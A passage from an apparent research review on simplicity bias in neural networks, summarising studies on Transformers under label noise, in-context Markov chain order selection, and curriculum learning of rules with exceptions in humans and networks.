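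On 3,200 randomly chosen functions, however, Transformers usually failed to recover the original function, even though their accuracy on noisy strings was close to the best possible. For a random function of many bits, flipping one bit changes the label half of the time. The formula that Peters and colleagues derive implies that, under 20% noise, flipping one bit changes the best predictor's label only 34% of the time. Transformers did worse on clean strings when the best predictor for noisy strings differed more from the original function in sensitivity.

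That comparison alone can't show a simplicity bias, because the simpler function also had the lower loss. Peters and colleagues therefore searched for a case in which the two functions would do almost equally well on noisy strings. In the function they chose, the label is positive if exactly three or four of eight relevant bits are 1. With 20% noise, the best predictor also accepts strings with two 1s. We can calculate how the two compare from this definition:

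| | Original function | Simpler function |
|---|---|---|
| Positive if the number of 1s is | 3 or 4 | 2, 3 or 4 |
| Average sensitivity | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Accuracy on noisy strings | 62.0% | 62.4% |
| Accuracy on clean strings | 100% | 89% |

The two functions disagree on about 1,100 of the 10,000 training strings. The simpler one is right on about 52% of those, so it fits the training data only slightly better than the original. The Transformers still moved towards the simpler function. The LSTMs also failed to learn the original, but they memorised the training set instead.

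Peters and colleagues then added a loss term that rewarded sensitive solutions. Most of the Transformers came much closer to the original function, which is good evidence that a preference for low sensitivity had kept them away from it. But the result covers one specially selected function, and the term worked only within a narrow range of strengths. The term also didn't help in another task where the simpler function was much more accurate on noisy strings.

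### Does a network fall back on simpler statistics?

If networks generally favoured simple explanations, a network trained only on complex patterns might still use a simpler explanation when it was enough to account for the data. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Occam's Razor* with Markov chains, which generate each symbol at random with probabilities that depend on the last few symbols. These probabilities depend only on the preceding symbol in an order-1 chain, and on the preceding three in an order-3 chain. Any order-1 chain can also be described as an order-3 chain in which the two earlier symbols make no difference.

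Every training sequence came from a new chain, so the networks had to estimate that chain's probabilities from the sequence. Transformers trained on an equal mix of order-1 and order-3 chains learned to tell them apart. Their predictions matched how often each symbol had followed the current one in order-1 sequences, and how often it had followed the last three symbols in order-3 sequences.

Transformers trained only on order-3 chains kept using the last three symbols when they read an order-1 sequence, although this made their predictions less accurate. With three possible symbols, for example, a sequence of 300 contains each single symbol about 100 times but each group of three only about 11 times, so estimates from single symbols would be about three times as precise. Networks trained only on order-2 chains also didn't switch to single symbols, and a similar experiment with linear regression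 had the same result.

Deora and colleagues explain the successful switching with Bayes' rule. For a long sequence, the log probability under a chain of a given order is roughly

best fit − (number of free probabilities / 2) × ln(sequence length)

With three symbols, an order-1 chain has 6 free probabilities and an order-3 chain has 54. If both fit a sequence of 300 symbols about equally well, the evidence favors the order-1 chain by about 137 nats. A learner that considered the two orders equally likely beforehand would be almost certain that the chain was order-1.

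Training only on random order-3 chains gives a model no basis for predicting an order-1 chain, so it does not compare the two orders. The preference for the simpler explanation therefore came mainly from the simple examples in the training data. The architecture also had some effect, since LSTMs had to be much larger than Transformers to pick the right order reliably.

Transformers learned order-1 chains more easily than order-3 chains from a mixed training set. Deora and colleagues varied the share of order-1 sequences from 10% to 90%. Even at 10%, Transformers learned to use order-1 statistics where appropriate. As the share rose, they took longer to learn the order-3 statistics, and when order-1 sequences were very common, they tended to treat order-3 sequences as order-1. Larger batches reduced this problem because each update included more order-3 sequences.

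In the same study, GPT-4 was given examples that fit both a simple rule (copy the first bit) and a more complex one (take the majority of three bits). Across 50 prompts, its answers mostly followed the simple rule on a new string for which the two rules gave different outputs. But the first bit is also the most prominent, so its position could explain the result instead of the rule's simplicity.

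These networks choose between explanations while reading a sequence, with their weights fixed, whereas the choice in the a^n b^n experiment happens during training. The Markov results therefore don't show which rule a network will learn first, but they are evidence against the idea that a trained Transformer will use the simplest sufficient rule regardless of its training data.

### A simple rule with exceptions

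A simple rule can also hinder learning when it isn't sufficient. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, asked 207 people to sort pictures of insects into "good" and "bad". The insects differed in three features, such as wing shape, each with two possible values. One feature gave the right answer for six of the eight possible insects and the wrong answer for the other two.

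Each person saw 240 insects and learned from feedback. For some, a quarter of the insects were exceptions throughout. Others started with no exceptions and saw more over time, until half the insects in the last block were exceptions. A third group saw the same proportions in reverse order. For each person, the researchers trained a small two-layer network on the same insects in the same order.

With the constant mix, both people and networks tended to learn the one-feature rule first. In the first block, people classified 44% of the exceptions correctly, which is worse than guessing, as we would expect if many people were applying the rule to them. The networks took a median of 48 trials to exceed 60% accuracy on ordinary insects and 144 on exceptions.

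This task also tests simplicity unusually directly, though Rubruck and colleagues don't point this out. In the constant mix, the one-feature rule is right 75% of the time. A rule based on whether that feature matches a particular one of the other two is also right 75% of the time, and it gets both exceptions right. The two rules correlate equally with the answer. Yet accuracy on the exceptions fell below chance in all 63 networks trained on the constant mix, so they had learned the one-feature rule before any of the matching rules. This is probably because the network receives each feature directly but has to construct a comparison between two of them.

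After training, the people and the networks took the same test. The table shows the share of each group that had learned the exceptions and the share that still used only the simple rule.

| Order of training | People: rule and exceptions | People: rule only | Networks: rule and exceptions | Networks: rule only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More exceptions over time | 65.3% | 22.2% | 51.4% | 19.4% |
| Constant mix | 44.4% | 30.2% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
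| Fewer exceptions over time | 19.4% | 56.9% | 29.2% | 58.3% |

Starting with the simple rule therefore helped, provided that the exceptions came later. Part of the advantage could have come from seeing more exceptions just before the test. To check this, the researchers gave every network one more block with the usual mix, and the gain in accuracy on exceptions shrank from 6.3 to 4.0 percentage points. They didn't run this check on people.

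The researchers chose the networks' learning rate and noise level to match the average human results, which makes the similarity between people and networks less surprising. But the benefit of adding exceptions gradually doesn't depend on that choice, since it appeared in 34 of the 35 combinations of the two settings they tried.

Rubruck and colleagues think that learning a simple rule teaches a learner to ignore the other features, and that gradually adding exceptions helps reverse this. They tested this in a second experiment with 1,027 people and matching networks. Before the main task, half the learners practised a rule based on one feature, and the other half practised one that required comparing two features.

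Among people who then trained on the constant mix, 41.7% of the one-feature group had learned the exceptions by the last block, compared with 51.4% of the two-feature group. When exceptions became more common over time, the figures were 78.8% and 73.4%. Practice with a simple rule made the exceptions harder to learn from a constant mix, but not from a gradually changing one.

The networks showed a similar pattern. After practice with one feature, their hidden units represented the eight insects along almost a single dimension, compared with nearly three dimensions after practice with two features. Gradually increasing the exceptions improved accuracy on them by 5.1 percentage points in the one-feature group and 1.8 in the two-feature group. When the researchers froze the hidden units at their random starting values, so that practice could not change what they represented, the improvement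 was about 11 points in both groups.

This matters for the proposal to train a network on the order rule alone before switching it to a^n b^n. Training on strings that only have to obey the order rule would reward the network for ignoring how many a's it had read, which could make it slower to learn to count, even if networks normally learn the order rule first. Researchers could compare an abrupt switch with a gradual increase in the share of a^n b^n strings to see whether the same remedy works.
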